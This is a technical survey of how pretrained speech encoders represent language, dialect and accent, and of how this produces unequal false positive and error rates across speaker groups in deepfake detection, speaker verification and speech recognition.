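# How speech classifiers encode language and dialect, and the unequal error rates that result

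## Speech classifiers, speaker groups and the two kinds of error

A speech classifier is a program that assigns a voice recording to a category. Banks use speech classifiers to check that a caller is the account holder, call centres to route callers by language, and journalists and forensic analysts to judge whether a clip is a deepfake, meaning speech that software has synthesised or converted from another person's voice. Speech recognition, which turns a recording into text, is closely related. Most of these systems are now built on a large neural network already trained on thousands of hours of speech. The network's output varies with the speaker's language and accent as well as the words, and the programs built on it make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others.

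In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) tested two versions of their deepfake detector on speech in seven languages, using the same cut-off for every test set. The larger version labelled 92.9% of the genuine Russian audiobook recordings as fake. The figure was 32.2% for Spanish and 15.4% for Arabic. The smaller version, trained on less than a tenth as much data, mislabelled at most 3.1% of the genuine recordings in any language.

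The test cannot show whether the detector treated Russian itself as a sign of synthesis, because the Russian recordings all came from one audiobook collection, M-AILABS, which has its own readers, microphones and editing. The detector did much better on the Spanish recordings, which also came from M-AILABS. This is slight evidence against the collection as a whole being the cause, though the Spanish readers were different people.

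### From recording to decision

Suppose someone submits a five-second voice message to a typical detector. The file holds a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 for each second, so 80,000 numbers here. A pretrained speech encoder, such as wav2vec 2.0, XLS-R, HuBERT or WavLM, converts that list into vectors. Its lower layers produce one vector for each overlapping 25-millisecond window of the waveform. A new window starts every 20 milliseconds, so the message yields about 250 of these frame vectors. The upper layers then recompute each vector using all the others, so the vector for a single vowel also depends on the voice, the room and the rest of the sentence. In the 300-million-parameter version of XLS-R, each frame vector holds 1,024 numbers.

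The user wants one verdict on the message, so the system pools the frame vectors into a single vector, most simply by averaging them:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Here h₁ to h_T are the frame vectors and e is the embedding of the whole recording. A small model, the classifier head, turns the embedding into a score. If the head is a single linear layer, it multiplies each of the embedding's 1,024 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a learned constant, so the score is s = w · e + b. This adds 1,025 trained values to the existing 300 million. The system calls the message synthetic if s is above a threshold. Some detectors reverse the scale and give genuine speech the higher scores.

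Xiao and Dang note that most deepfake detectors follow this plan. Their own detector instead feeds the encoder's output to a language model and computes the log-probabilities of two answer sentences, one calling the recording a fake and one calling it genuine. The difference between the two is the score, which is still a single number compared with a single cut-off.

Other tasks change the last steps. In speaker verification, the score is the similarity between the new embedding and the one stored when the customer enrolled. Language identification scores each candidate language and picks the one with the highest score. Speech recognition skips the pooling because it transcribes the words from the frame vectors.

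The number of errors a classifier makes depends heavily on the threshold people choose. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024) describes a test of three commercial detectors on 84 short English clips, about half of them real radio speech and half clones of the same reporters. One company, AI Voice Detector, counted any clip with a 60% or higher probability of being AI-generated as fake, and its tool got 20 clips wrong. After its interview with NPR, the company changed the rule to count clips at 80% or above as fake, those under 20% as real, and the rest as inconclusive. The percentages for most clips did not change, but the tool now had 5 wrong answers and 32 inconclusive ones.

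### Where the encoder's training data comes from

Developers train most speech encoders without transcripts. The network learns by predicting hidden stretches of a recording from the audio on either side. wav2vec 2.0 picks the true hidden sound out of a set of decoys, while HuBERT assigns each hidden frame to one of a few hundred sound categories that a clustering program derived beforehand. OpenAI's Whisper is an exception, because its developers trained it on speech paired with text.

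A network can make better predictions if it registers the language of a recording, because the sounds that can plausibly fill a gap differ from language to language. For example, a run of consonants that is ordinary in Polish would be very odd in Japanese. There is good evidence that encoders do retain information about the language, even though this procedure does not label it.

Self-supervised speech models learn without transcripts, so developers can train them on whatever recordings they can collect in bulk, and those are mostly in English and a few other widely recorded languages. The original wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learned from English alone. XLS-R covers 128 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' recordings, is also uneven across languages. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026)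 calls a language low-resource if Common Voice has under 100 hours of scripted speech in it, and 45 of the 66 languages in the study met that definition.

A classifier is also trained on labelled examples for its own task, and these are often even less varied than the encoder's training data. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) took XLS-R, which was pretrained on 128 languages, trained it further on English examples of real and partly faked speech, and found that it performed poorly on seven other languages. Pretraining an encoder on many languages therefore does not guarantee that a classifier built on it will work in those languages.

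### Languages, dialects and accents

In linguistics, an accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own words and grammar. A person from Newcastle reading a newspaper aloud will probably speak standard English with a Geordie accent, and may use Geordie dialect at home. Every speaker has an accent. Markl and Lai explain in *Everyone has an accent* that people who describe a speaker as having none usually mean that the speaker uses the variety with the highest status. In Britain that has been Received Pronunciation, which upper-class families and private schools passed on.

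Social convention separates languages as much as linguistic difference does. Danish and Norwegian count as two languages even though their speakers can often understand each other, while Moroccans and Iraqis, who may struggle to, both count as Arabic speakers. Prestige also affects which varieties people accept as legitimate. Linguists have documented since the 1960s that African American English has its own consistent grammar, but *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) describes how schools, employers and now speech technology have continued to treat it as defective standard English.

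A speaker's first language is their L1, and a language they learn later is an L2. L2 speech carries over sound patterns from the L1, so listeners can often guess where a speaker grew up. The label "non-native" is imprecise. Markl and Lai read 66 papers on accent variation from Interspeech, the main speech technology conference, and only 12 named the accent in the title. One study they describe classed American, British and Australian speakers as native and Korean, Japanese and Philippine speakers as learners, but put Indian speakers on a separate scale from "subtle" to "very thick". Speakers who share an L1 also differ widely in their L2 speech. An error rate for "accented English" is therefore an average over people whose speech may have very little in common.

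### Confounds

A confound is a property that correlates with what a classifier is supposed to measure and influences its decisions instead. If most of the genuine speech in a deepfake detector's training set is American English, the detector can lower its training error by scoring American English as genuine. It will then be wrong about real people who speak differently. A developer quoted by the Mozilla Foundation says a detector may classify a voice as a deepfake if the speaker's accent was not in its training data. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) similarly warns that a detector may confuse the acoustics of a language with the traces of synthesis.

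Confounds are hard to separate even in a single case. TikTok viewers asked whether the voice of Isaine Blatry, a French video producer at ITV News, was AI-generated. *Why do some followers think our social videos are voiced by AI?* (Blatry, 2024) discusses her accent in English as a possible cause, but a voice actors' agent gave her another explanation, that editors often remove breaths and background noise from such videos. The listeners in this case were human, and nobody could say which cue had misled them.

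### Counting errors

A detector can flag a genuine recording as fake, which is a false positive, or pass a fake as genuine, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of genuine recordings it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of fakes it misses. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 recordings in two languages, all with the same threshold.

| | Genuine, passed | Genuine, flagged | Fake, flagged | Fake, missed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
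|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 392 | 8 | 384 | 16 | 2% | 4% |
| Language B | 80 | 20 | 99 | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| Both | 472 | 28 | 483 | 17 | 5.6% | 3.4% |

The false positive rate for language B is 20%, because the detector flagged 20 of the 100 genuine recordings in that language. The detector's maker could fairly advertise its overall accuracy of 95.5%, but a speaker of language B is ten times as likely to be falsely accused as a speaker of language A. The effect is worse in ordinary use, where nearly all recordings are genuine. If 10,000 messages in language B include 10 fakes, this detector will flag about 10 fakes and 1,998 genuine messages.

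Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same, and a lower EER is better. It is convenient for comparing detectors because it is a single number, but testers find that threshold afterwards, using the correct answers, and can find a different one for every test set. Xiao and Dang could therefore report an EER of 1.95% or less within each language, including Russian, for a detector that called 92.9% of genuine Russian recordings fake at a common threshold. With a threshold set for the Russian recordings alone, it would have made few mistakes. According to *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), most studies of deepfake detectors report accuracy or EER and do not measure how the errors are distributed across groups.

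Some test sets can reveal only one kind of error. Borodin and colleagues fixed each detector's threshold on older benchmarks, then ran the detectors on a corpus of only synthetic speech. One detector, nes2net, caught 99.80% of the Chechen fakes and 0.01% of the Catalan ones. The synthesisers differed between the two languages, so language is not the only possible cause. Because the corpus has no genuine speech, the test cannot measure how many real Chechen speakers the detector would have flagged as fake.

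Speech recognition needs a different measure, because a transcript can be partly right. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "she was going to the clinic today" and the system writes "she was gone to a clinic", the transcript has two substitutions and one deletion for seven spoken words, a WER of 43%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%.

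### Who bears the cost

When a detector misses a fake, the error may harm the person whose voice was cloned and anyone who believed the clip. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) is about criminal cases in which one side presents a cloned recording as proof that the accused said something. It advises forensic examiners to use a detector's score only after validating and calibrating the detector for conditions like those of the case, and otherwise to treat the recording's origin as inconclusive.

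A false accusation of fakery harms the real speaker and anyone who needs the recording as evidence. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that online detectors flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. It does not connect the mistake with his language. Human listeners are an unreliable fallback, too. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners correctly identified 72.7% of genuine clips in 2021 and only 64.1% in 2026, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed.

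Voice login at a bank reverses the labels. A positive decision means that the caller matches the enrolled customer, so a false negative locks the customer out and a false positive lets an impostor in. The locked-out customer knows at once that something went wrong, but may not know that the system wrongly rejects people with the same accent more often.

Classifiers sometimes return no decision because they do not support the speaker's language, and error rates do not count these failures. According to anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, some tools could not analyse a clip that supposedly caught a former Cambodian prime minister ordering a killing, because they did not support Khmer.

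### Containing, using and erring

Discussions of bias in speech systems often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that an embedding contains information about the speaker's language, that the classifier uses this information, and that this use leads to unequal errors.

To find out whether embeddings contain information about a speaker's language, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the language from the embeddings alone. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the embeddings contain that information. A deepfake detector that uses the same embeddings may still ignore it. If the detector's linear head puts no weight on the directions in which languages differ, a speaker's language can change the embedding a lot without changing the score.

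To show that a classifier's score depends on language, a researcher has to change the language, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, did something similar for speaker identity, which in standard training sets is correlated with whether a clip is real. They put 500 utterances through voice conversion, which changes the voice but keeps the words, and measured how much the detector's score changed. Converted speech is itself a kind of fake, so some of the change may have come from the conversion. Language is even harder to isolate, because a speaker who switches language also changes the words, the rhythm and often the pitch.

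Unequal errors are the easiest of the three to demonstrate, since it is enough to count false positives and false negatives for each group at the threshold in use. Their cause is harder to establish. Some groups record on worse equipment. In WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), Richard Ngamita, who runs a civic technology group in Ghana, says that cheap phones make poor recordings that confuse detectors. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026), a study of software that identifies which synthesiser made a clip, traces much of the apparent gap between languages to the small number of speakers in the training data. A classifier can also use language without treating groups unequally, if language changes the score too little to move many recordings across the threshold. The 92.9% figure for Russian audiobooks is strong evidence of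 unequal errors. To find out whether the detector was responding to Russian or to the way those readers were recorded, researchers would need to test the same readers in two languages, or many Russian speakers on ordinary phones.

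## What pretrained speech models retain about language, dialect and accent

A simple classifier can usually identify a recording's language from an encoder's embeddings, and often the speaker's broad region. It is harder to establish how much of this success depends on the speech itself, because in many datasets each language or region was recorded with different equipment and a different kind of speaker.

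### Probes, centroids, clusters and plots

Most researchers use a probe, usually a logistic regression, and test it on held-out recordings. They compare its accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two equally common languages. High accuracy means that a linear classifier head could also use the information, but not that any particular system does, as *Probing in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges in its study of regional varieties of Mandarin. Low accuracy is inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear model cannot pick up.

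Another approach is to average each language's embeddings into a centroid and measure the distances between centroids. Most studies use the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. These distances show which languages lie close together, but not whether their recordings overlap, because averaging discards the spread. Centroids can also help check what a probe depends on. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) subtracts each language's centroid before training a probe for meaning. If the probe's accuracy changes, it had relied partly on directions specific to a language or its speakers.

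Clustering programs sort recordings or centroids into groups by distance alone. A common method joins the two closest items and repeats until everything is in one tree. It produces a tree from any set of distances, so researchers need to check the result against something independent, such as a dialect map.

Many papers also include a scatter plot in which t-SNE or UMAP has reduced hundreds of dimensions to two. Both methods try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close but distort larger distances, so a wide gap in the plot may not correspond to a wide gap between the embeddings. A plot can also fail to show information that the embeddings contain. In *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations* (2022), de Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues trained three small encoders on 3,200 hours of speech each, one on English audiobooks, one on French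 audiobooks and one on both. They then cut 20 hours of Common Voice recordings into single speech sounds, or phones, and computed an embedding for each. A t-SNE plot of 6,000 phones separated English from French for the bilingual encoder but showed no clear separation for the other two.

The probes misjudged the language of 21.7% of phones with the English-only encoder, 20.8% with the French-only one and 8.2% with the bilingual one, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then penalised the probes for using many of the embedding's 256 numbers. With the bilingual encoder, a probe that used a single number still had an error rate of only 13.2%. With the English-only encoder, the same penalty raised the error rate to 49.4%. The monolingual encoders had spread the language information over many dimensions, so it was not visible in the plot. Gender was easier to detect than language in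 all three encoders, with error rates of 4.6% to 6.3%.

### Distances between 106 languages

In *Neighbors and relatives*, Törö, Suni and Šimko (2025) made a much larger comparison, running Common Voice recordings in 106 languages through a version of XLS-R that had already been further trained to identify languages from YouTube clips. Male and female voices differed along four of the five directions in which the embeddings varied most. The researchers therefore applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, before computing a centroid for each language.

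Across all pairs of languages, the distance between centroids had a correlation of 0.48 with lexical distance, a measure of how much two languages differ in the sound of 40 basic words. Its correlation with geographical distance was 0.41, and the two measures together explained about 31% of the variation in centroid distance. Among languages of the same family, the lexical correlation rose to 0.66. Among unrelated languages it fell to 0.06, while the geographical correlation was still 0.31.

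Hindi and Urdu were the closest pair. Basque, which has no known relatives, was closer to Spanish than word lists and geography would predict, as Irish was to English. The researchers attribute such cases to bilingualism. They also noticed that many volunteers recording Celtic and some Uralic languages sounded strongly influenced by the majority language, so the closeness may accurately reflect how those people speak. A classifier may therefore treat a language missing from its training data like an unrelated neighbouring language.

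The researchers used language labels both to train XLS-R further and in the discriminant analysis, so self-supervised training alone might not produce these distances. The trees were also unstable. When the researchers removed Breton, French joined the other Romance languages, and Hebrew moved from beside French to beside Persian. The distances were more stable than the trees, given enough recordings. Distances from repeated samples correlated at only about 0.5 with 10 recordings per language, but above 0.9 with 50.

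### Dialects within a language

Encoders can pick up differences within a language from very little speech. *Quantifying Language Variation Acoustically with Few Resources* (Bartelds and Wieling, 2022) used recordings of the same ten words from 106 places in the Netherlands, about six seconds of speech per place. For each pair of places, Bartelds and Wieling lined up the frame vectors of each word, stretching one recording in time to fit the other, and averaged the differences over the ten words. They then clustered the places into four groups and compared these with the Frisian, Low Saxon, Limburgish and standard Dutch areas.

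The best model, a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on Dutch, had a mismatch score of 0.20, compared with 0.46 for the traditional method of counting differences between phonetic transcriptions. The encoder's pretraining data included no Frisian, Low Saxon or Limburgish. An English encoder scored 0.34, and so did a version of it with additional Dutch pretraining. Everyone said the same words, so the groups cannot reflect differences in topic. The researchers picked the best layer using the same data they used to report the scores, which may make all three encoders look better than they are.

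Törö, Suni and Šimko (2024), in *Emergent Dialectal Patterns*, studied spontaneous speech from 5,457 Finns in 17 regions. A single classifier for all 17 never predicted some of them, so the researchers trained separate classifiers for each pair of regions. They used the accuracy of these classifiers as a distance, treating two regions as close if a classifier could not tell them apart. Clustering the distances split Finland into a northeastern and a southwestern half, much as dialectologists do. The researchers balanced men and women but not age, income or education, and they noted that people in richer areas may own better recording equipment.

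*A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) computed embeddings for one sentence read aloud by speakers of six American dialects. The tree of dialects built from these embeddings was identical to one that other researchers had obtained from human listeners' judgements. The paper treats a dialect as a shift of the whole cloud of embeddings in one direction, which is also the assumption behind subtracting a centroid.

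### Layers

Each layer of an encoder produces its own vectors, so researchers can probe the layers separately. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* for 24 encoders, using more than 50,000 English utterances from seven corpora. On average, accent was easiest to identify from the vectors 57% of the way up in Transformers and 35% of the way up in Conformers, a related design that adds a convolution step to every layer.

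Whisper models made up 12 of the 17 Transformers, so the Transformer average mostly reflects them. In all 12, accent peaked between 58% and 75% of the way up the network. It peaked at 62% in WavLM, but at about 27% in wav2vec 2.0 and both versions of HuBERT, earlier than in the average Conformer. A finding about one encoder, such as the grouping of English recordings by the speaker's L1 in Whisper's deeper layers, may therefore not hold at the same depth in another.

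*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) studied one feature of African American English, dropping a consonant from clusters such as the "st" in "test". Probes on wav2vec 2.0 improved in layers 3 to 5 and again around layers 8 to 10, then got worse. Probes on Whisper improved and then levelled off.

*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) compared four 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. In the lowest layers, probes identified phones and tones about equally well regardless of pretraining language. A mostly small advantage for the model's own language appeared around layers 4 to 6. Probes identified speakers best around layers 2 to 4.

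A system that takes only the last layer may miss much of this information. Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) report in *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* that a wav2vec 2.0 encoder performed close to chance at identifying four languages until they fine-tuned it, though they give no figures. The choice of layer is one possible reason for the poor performance before fine-tuning.

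### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning continues an encoder's training on a labelled task and mostly changes the upper layers. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) tested this on speech in Garhwali, a language of northern India, by training small transcription probes on a 24-layer encoder before and after fine-tuning. The probe's word error rate fell by 9 percentage points at layer 4 and by 53 at layer 24. The test covered a single training run and measured only transcription, but it suggests that accent information in the lower layers could survive fine-tuning largely intact.

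The information that higher layers retain depends on the task. *Analyzing Language and Geographical Variation in Speech Representations Across 60 Indic Languages* (Kumar J, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses speech in 60 languages from 165 Indian districts. Many languages appear in several districts, which gives 386 language-district combinations with about three hours of speech each. The researchers fine-tuned the small base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 to predict either the language alone or the language and district together. They then trained probes to tell districts apart within each language, with different speakers in the training and test sets.

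| Fine-tuning task | Size of data set | District probe accuracy, Whisper | District probe accuracy, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and district | 1,158 hours | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Language only | 180 hours | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Language only | 1,158 hours | 86.9% | 59.9% |

Training wav2vec 2.0 further to identify only language made districts much harder to tell apart. This makes sense because a network can lower its error on that task by representing all recordings in a language more similarly. Whisper kept its district information and gained some more. Training on districts as well as languages left Whisper's language identification accuracy at 84.8% but reduced wav2vec 2.0's from 81.9% to 71.6%.

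Fine-tuning for the same purpose can thus erase regional variation in one encoder and preserve it in another. The table compares only fine-tuned models, so it does not show how much district information the encoders had before fine-tuning. Speakers from the same district may also have used similar phones or recorded in similar surroundings, and using different speakers for training and testing does not control for this.

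### Separate directions for phones, tones and speakers

An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If a change of phone moves the point along one set of directions, and a change of speaker moves it along another set orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, an engineer could flatten the space along the speaker directions. This would remove the differences between speakers and preserve the differences between phones.

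Gubian and colleagues tested whether their four models have this structure. They computed a centroid for every phone and every speaker and found the directions in which each set of centroids varies. Then they deleted the speaker directions and measured the fraction of the variation among phones that remained. A fraction of 1 means the two sets of directions are orthogonal, and a fraction near 0 means they nearly coincide. Phones and speakers were largely orthogonal regardless of the pretraining or test language. Tones were also largely orthogonal to both, though slightly less so.

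Gubian and colleagues did not look for language directions, and there is reason to doubt that these would separate as cleanly. They suspect that directions are orthogonal when the two properties vary independently, as a speaker's voice and the phones in a sentence mostly do. Tones and phones are most independent in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai, and the tone and phone directions were also most orthogonal in Mandarin and least in Thai. The researchers call this evidence far from conclusive because it covers only three languages.

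If they are right, language directions should overlap with phone directions, since languages differ in which phones they use and how they combine them. Deleting the language directions would then also remove some phonetic detail. Language and gender have no such link, and in the bilingual encoder that de Seyssel and colleagues trained, the few dimensions that best predicted language were different from those that best predicted gender.

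### What pretraining on one language adds

Gubian and colleagues found only a modest benefit from pretraining on the language under test, but such pretraining can matter a good deal for a finished system. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) pretrained a wav2vec 2.0 model on 831 hours of Dutch and compared it with one pretrained on 960 hours of English and another pretrained on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, including 4,500 hours of Dutch. They fine-tuned all three on the same 78 hours of transcribed Dutch, then measured word error rates on five test sets.

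| Test set | Same collection as the Dutch model's pretraining data? | Dutch | Multilingual | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Dutch Corpus, read speech | Yes | 10.4% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Audiobooks | Yes | 15.4% | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| Common Voice | Yes | 21.0% | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| News and telephone calls | No | 25.2% | 37.2% | 53.1% |
| Face-to-face conversation | No | 65.6% | 78.8% | 84.4% |

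The Dutch model's advantage on the first three sets could be partly due to familiarity with the collections, but it also did best on the other two. Its pretraining data included conversations, while the English model was pretrained on audiobooks and the multilingual one on parliamentary debates. So some of the Dutch model's lead on conversational speech probably comes from the style of the recordings rather than the language.

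The size of the advantage also depended on the method of measurement. Probes for 37 Dutch phones showed a clear advantage for the Dutch model, but direct comparisons of distances, which involve no training, often did not. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the language-specific information occupies a small part of the embedding space, where a trained probe can find it but it has little effect on overall distances. An encoder can thus look nearly language-neutral in a distance comparison and still hold language information that a classifier head could use.

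### Microphones, rooms and speaking style

A probe that separates two languages may have found a difference between microphones if the recordings in each language come from a different archive. Encoders do retain such differences. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) says their representations may contain information about the recording channel. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a probe on layer 27 of Whisper could separate noisy from clean speech with 90% accuracy, and that four English accents were also decodable from the encoder.

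Language identification systems can do much worse on recordings from outside the collection they were trained on. *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition* (2021) trained systems separately on three collections of Indian languages. Their average equal error rates were 11.8%, 27.2% and 11.2% on speech from their own collection, and far higher on the other collections, which differed in channel and background noise. The *SIGTYP 2021 Shared Task* (2021) was a contest on the same problem. Entrants trained systems on Bible readings in 16 languages, mostly with one speaker per language, and the systems then had to identify the languages in recordings of other speakers.

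Derrida and colleagues tested the effect of sound quality by altering the same utterances in several ways. MMS-LID-126, a leading system for 126 languages, identified the language of 96.4% of the clean recordings from one corpus. Its accuracy fell to 79.1% with background conversation, which was sometimes louder than the speaker, and to 71.4% after compression with LPC-10, a low-quality speech codec. A version trained on compressed speech reached 92.2% on the compressed recordings. The codec had therefore preserved most of the language information, but in a form that the original classifier could not fully use.

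Guillaume, Wisniewski and Michaud (2023), in *From 'Snippet-lects' to Doculects and Dialects*, examined the objection that a probe may be recognising speakers or recording conditions instead of language. They used fieldwork recordings of endangered languages, where this problem is especially serious. Most of their 13 varieties had one speaker, and the same linguist had often recorded related dialects with the same microphone. A probe on frozen XLSR-53 embeddings of five-second clips scored 0.95 out of 1 at naming the variety. The score fell to 0.86 when clips from the same file were kept out of both training and test data at once.

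As a control, the researchers trained a probe to predict which file a clip came from. It scored 0.45, lower than the variety probe, and they took this as a sign that the variety probe relied largely on linguistic information. This reading is generous. Each variety had between 2 and 50 files, so the file probe had to choose among at least 26 labels and probably many more. With that many labels, a score of 0.45 suggests that the embeddings hold a lot of information about individual recordings.

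In a stricter test, the probe had to identify the language of a dialect it had not been trained on. It scored 0.57 across five languages, with 0.84 for Na, a language of southwestern China, and 0.09 for Nepali, where the recordings of one of the two dialects were mainly sung epics. The Na result is fairly good evidence that the embeddings capture something the language's dialects share, although a shared recording setup could have raised the score.

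The study with the most thorough controls is *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2026), which covers German. It uses a single corpus of 500 speakers from nine regions, who read numbers, commands and sentences aloud. Nearly all of them also spoke freely, as if to someone from home. The researchers trained classifiers on ten kinds of embedding or acoustic measurement and tested them on new speakers. Each classifier's score is the share of each region's speakers it classified correctly, averaged over the nine regions, so guessing gives 0.11.

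On read speech, Whisper's encoder scored 0.489, and WavLM, XLSR and HuBERT scored between 0.385 and 0.397. With the regions grouped into three broad areas, Whisper reached 0.767. A model that predicted the speaker's home town from Whisper embeddings had a median error of 148 km, compared with 242 km for always guessing the average location.

Much of this survived the controls for speaker and recording:

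- Age and sex alone gave a score of 0.141, and removing their influence from the embeddings changed the results by less than 0.02.
- When the test sentences were different from the training sentences, Whisper's score fell from about 0.48 to 0.40.
- With the same microphone in training and testing the average score was 0.36, and with different microphones it was 0.27. The microphone therefore accounts for part of the result, but the classifier still did much better than guessing.

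Speaking style mattered far more. A Whisper-based classifier trained on read speech scored 0.11 on spontaneous speech, the same as guessing, and one trained on spontaneous speech scored 0.18 on read speech. The median error in locating speakers rose to 363 km, worse than always guessing the average location. A classifier trained and tested on spontaneous speech scored 0.431, so spontaneous speech was not harder in itself. Both styles contained regional information, but a classifier that had learned to find it in one could not find it in the other. Linke, Kádár and colleagues (2023), in *What do self-supervised speech representations encode?*, had already found cases where recordings in the same style resembled each other more than recordings in the same regional variety.

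ECAPA, an encoder trained to recognise individual speakers, was weak at identifying regions, with a score of about 0.25, but it lost almost nothing when the speaking style changed. Across the ten kinds of embedding, those that kept a speaker's read and spontaneous recordings close together also tended to transfer better between styles. Perez-Toro and colleagues call this link exploratory because they had only ten kinds of embedding, some of them related, and the link is not statistically significant after they correct for testing several correlations. It also loses significance when they leave out the two speaker-recognition encoders.

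## How a language signal changes error rates

Embeddings that differ by language can produce equal or unequal error rates, depending on how the classifier head combines the embedding's values. A linear head is simple enough to analyze exactly.

### Splitting the score into parts

Take a deepfake detector with a linear head, in which a higher score means that the recording is more likely to be fake. Write the embedding x of a recording as a sum:

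x = c + y·t + n

Here c is the centroid of genuine speech in the recording's language. The vector t is the task component, the change that synthesis typically makes to an embedding, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for genuine speech. The noise n covers everything else, such as the voice, the words and the room. The score then has separate parts too:

s = w·x + b = w·c + y(w·t) + w·n + b

If languages A and B differ only in their centroids, scores in B are on average w·(c_B − c_A) higher than in A, for both genuine and fake speech. When w is orthogonal to c_B − c_A, this difference is zero, and the error rates are the same in both languages even though the embeddings encode language.

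A probe can use a gap between language centroids in any direction, but only the gap along the head's weight vector w affects the detector's scores. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and w = (1, 0), so that the head uses only the first number. If the centroid of language A is at (0, 0) and that of B is at (0, 10), a probe can identify the language from the second number almost without error, yet the scores in the two languages have the same distribution. If B's centroid moves to (0.8, 10), the probe's accuracy hardly changes, but every score in B rises by 0.8.

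Orthogonality rules out only a difference in average scores. In one language, noise may still spread the scores more widely, or synthesis may move embeddings a shorter distance along w. The head may also have learned from training data in which most recordings in one language were fake.

Suppose genuine recordings have a mean score of 0 and fakes a mean of 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so 6.7% of genuine recordings score above it and 6.7% of fakes score below it. The table shows the error rates in a language when one thing changes and the threshold stays the same.

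| What changes for the language | False positive rate | False negative rate | Equal error rate within the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| All scores are 0.8 higher | 24.2% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| The standard deviation is 1.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 80% of its training clips were fake | 15.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% of its training clips were fake | 2.5% | 15.0% | 6.7% |

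### Language information that has little effect

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested whether moving embeddings from one group's centroid towards another's reduces speech recognition errors. They used Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 without retraining them. Probes could tell English speakers from England, the United States, South Asia, Canada and Australia apart well above chance. The researchers then computed the difference between the centroids of a group with a high word error rate and a group with a low one, and added it to every frame vector at one layer.

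The largest improvement was in HuBERT's transcription of 36 Spanish speakers reading an English passage. The share of their recordings that a probe labelled as coming from English speakers rose from 2.8% to 47.2%, but their word error rate fell only from 11.96% to 11.27%. The rate for native English speakers was 3.30%, so the change closed about 8% of the gap. Bourrel and colleagues chose this setting and 21 others after a wider search, so the true effect is probably even smaller. In a wav2vec 2.0 test with male and female speakers, the share of men's recordings that the next layer's probe labelled female rose from 8% to almost 100%, but the word error rate rose slightly.

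Adding a fixed vector is a crude intervention, however, because later layers may cancel it and a recogniser could use accent differently for different sounds. Adding the same vector to every recording also cannot reduce the scatter of a group's embeddings, so the result is what one would expect if scatter caused most of the gap.

Another approach is to check whether classifiers do worse in the languages that are easiest to identify. In *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to distinguish spontaneous from read speech in 22 Indian languages, using five frozen encoders. They included IEMOCAP, a collection of acted English dialogues, as a reference. For each language, they also measured the share of recordings whose language a probe identified correctly.

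With wav2vec 2.0, languages that were easier to identify tended to have lower accuracy on the spontaneous-speech task (correlation −0.62). The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for Whisper (−0.37) and for Vaani (−0.15), an encoder trained on Indian languages. Whisper and Vaani were also the most accurate encoders overall.

Each correlation is based on only 23 points, so the contrast between encoders is less certain than it looks. With so few points, a correlation must have a magnitude of at least about 0.41 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and Whisper's falls just short. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly −0.82 to −0.28 for wav2vec 2.0 and −0.68 to 0.05 for Whisper, overlap a good deal.

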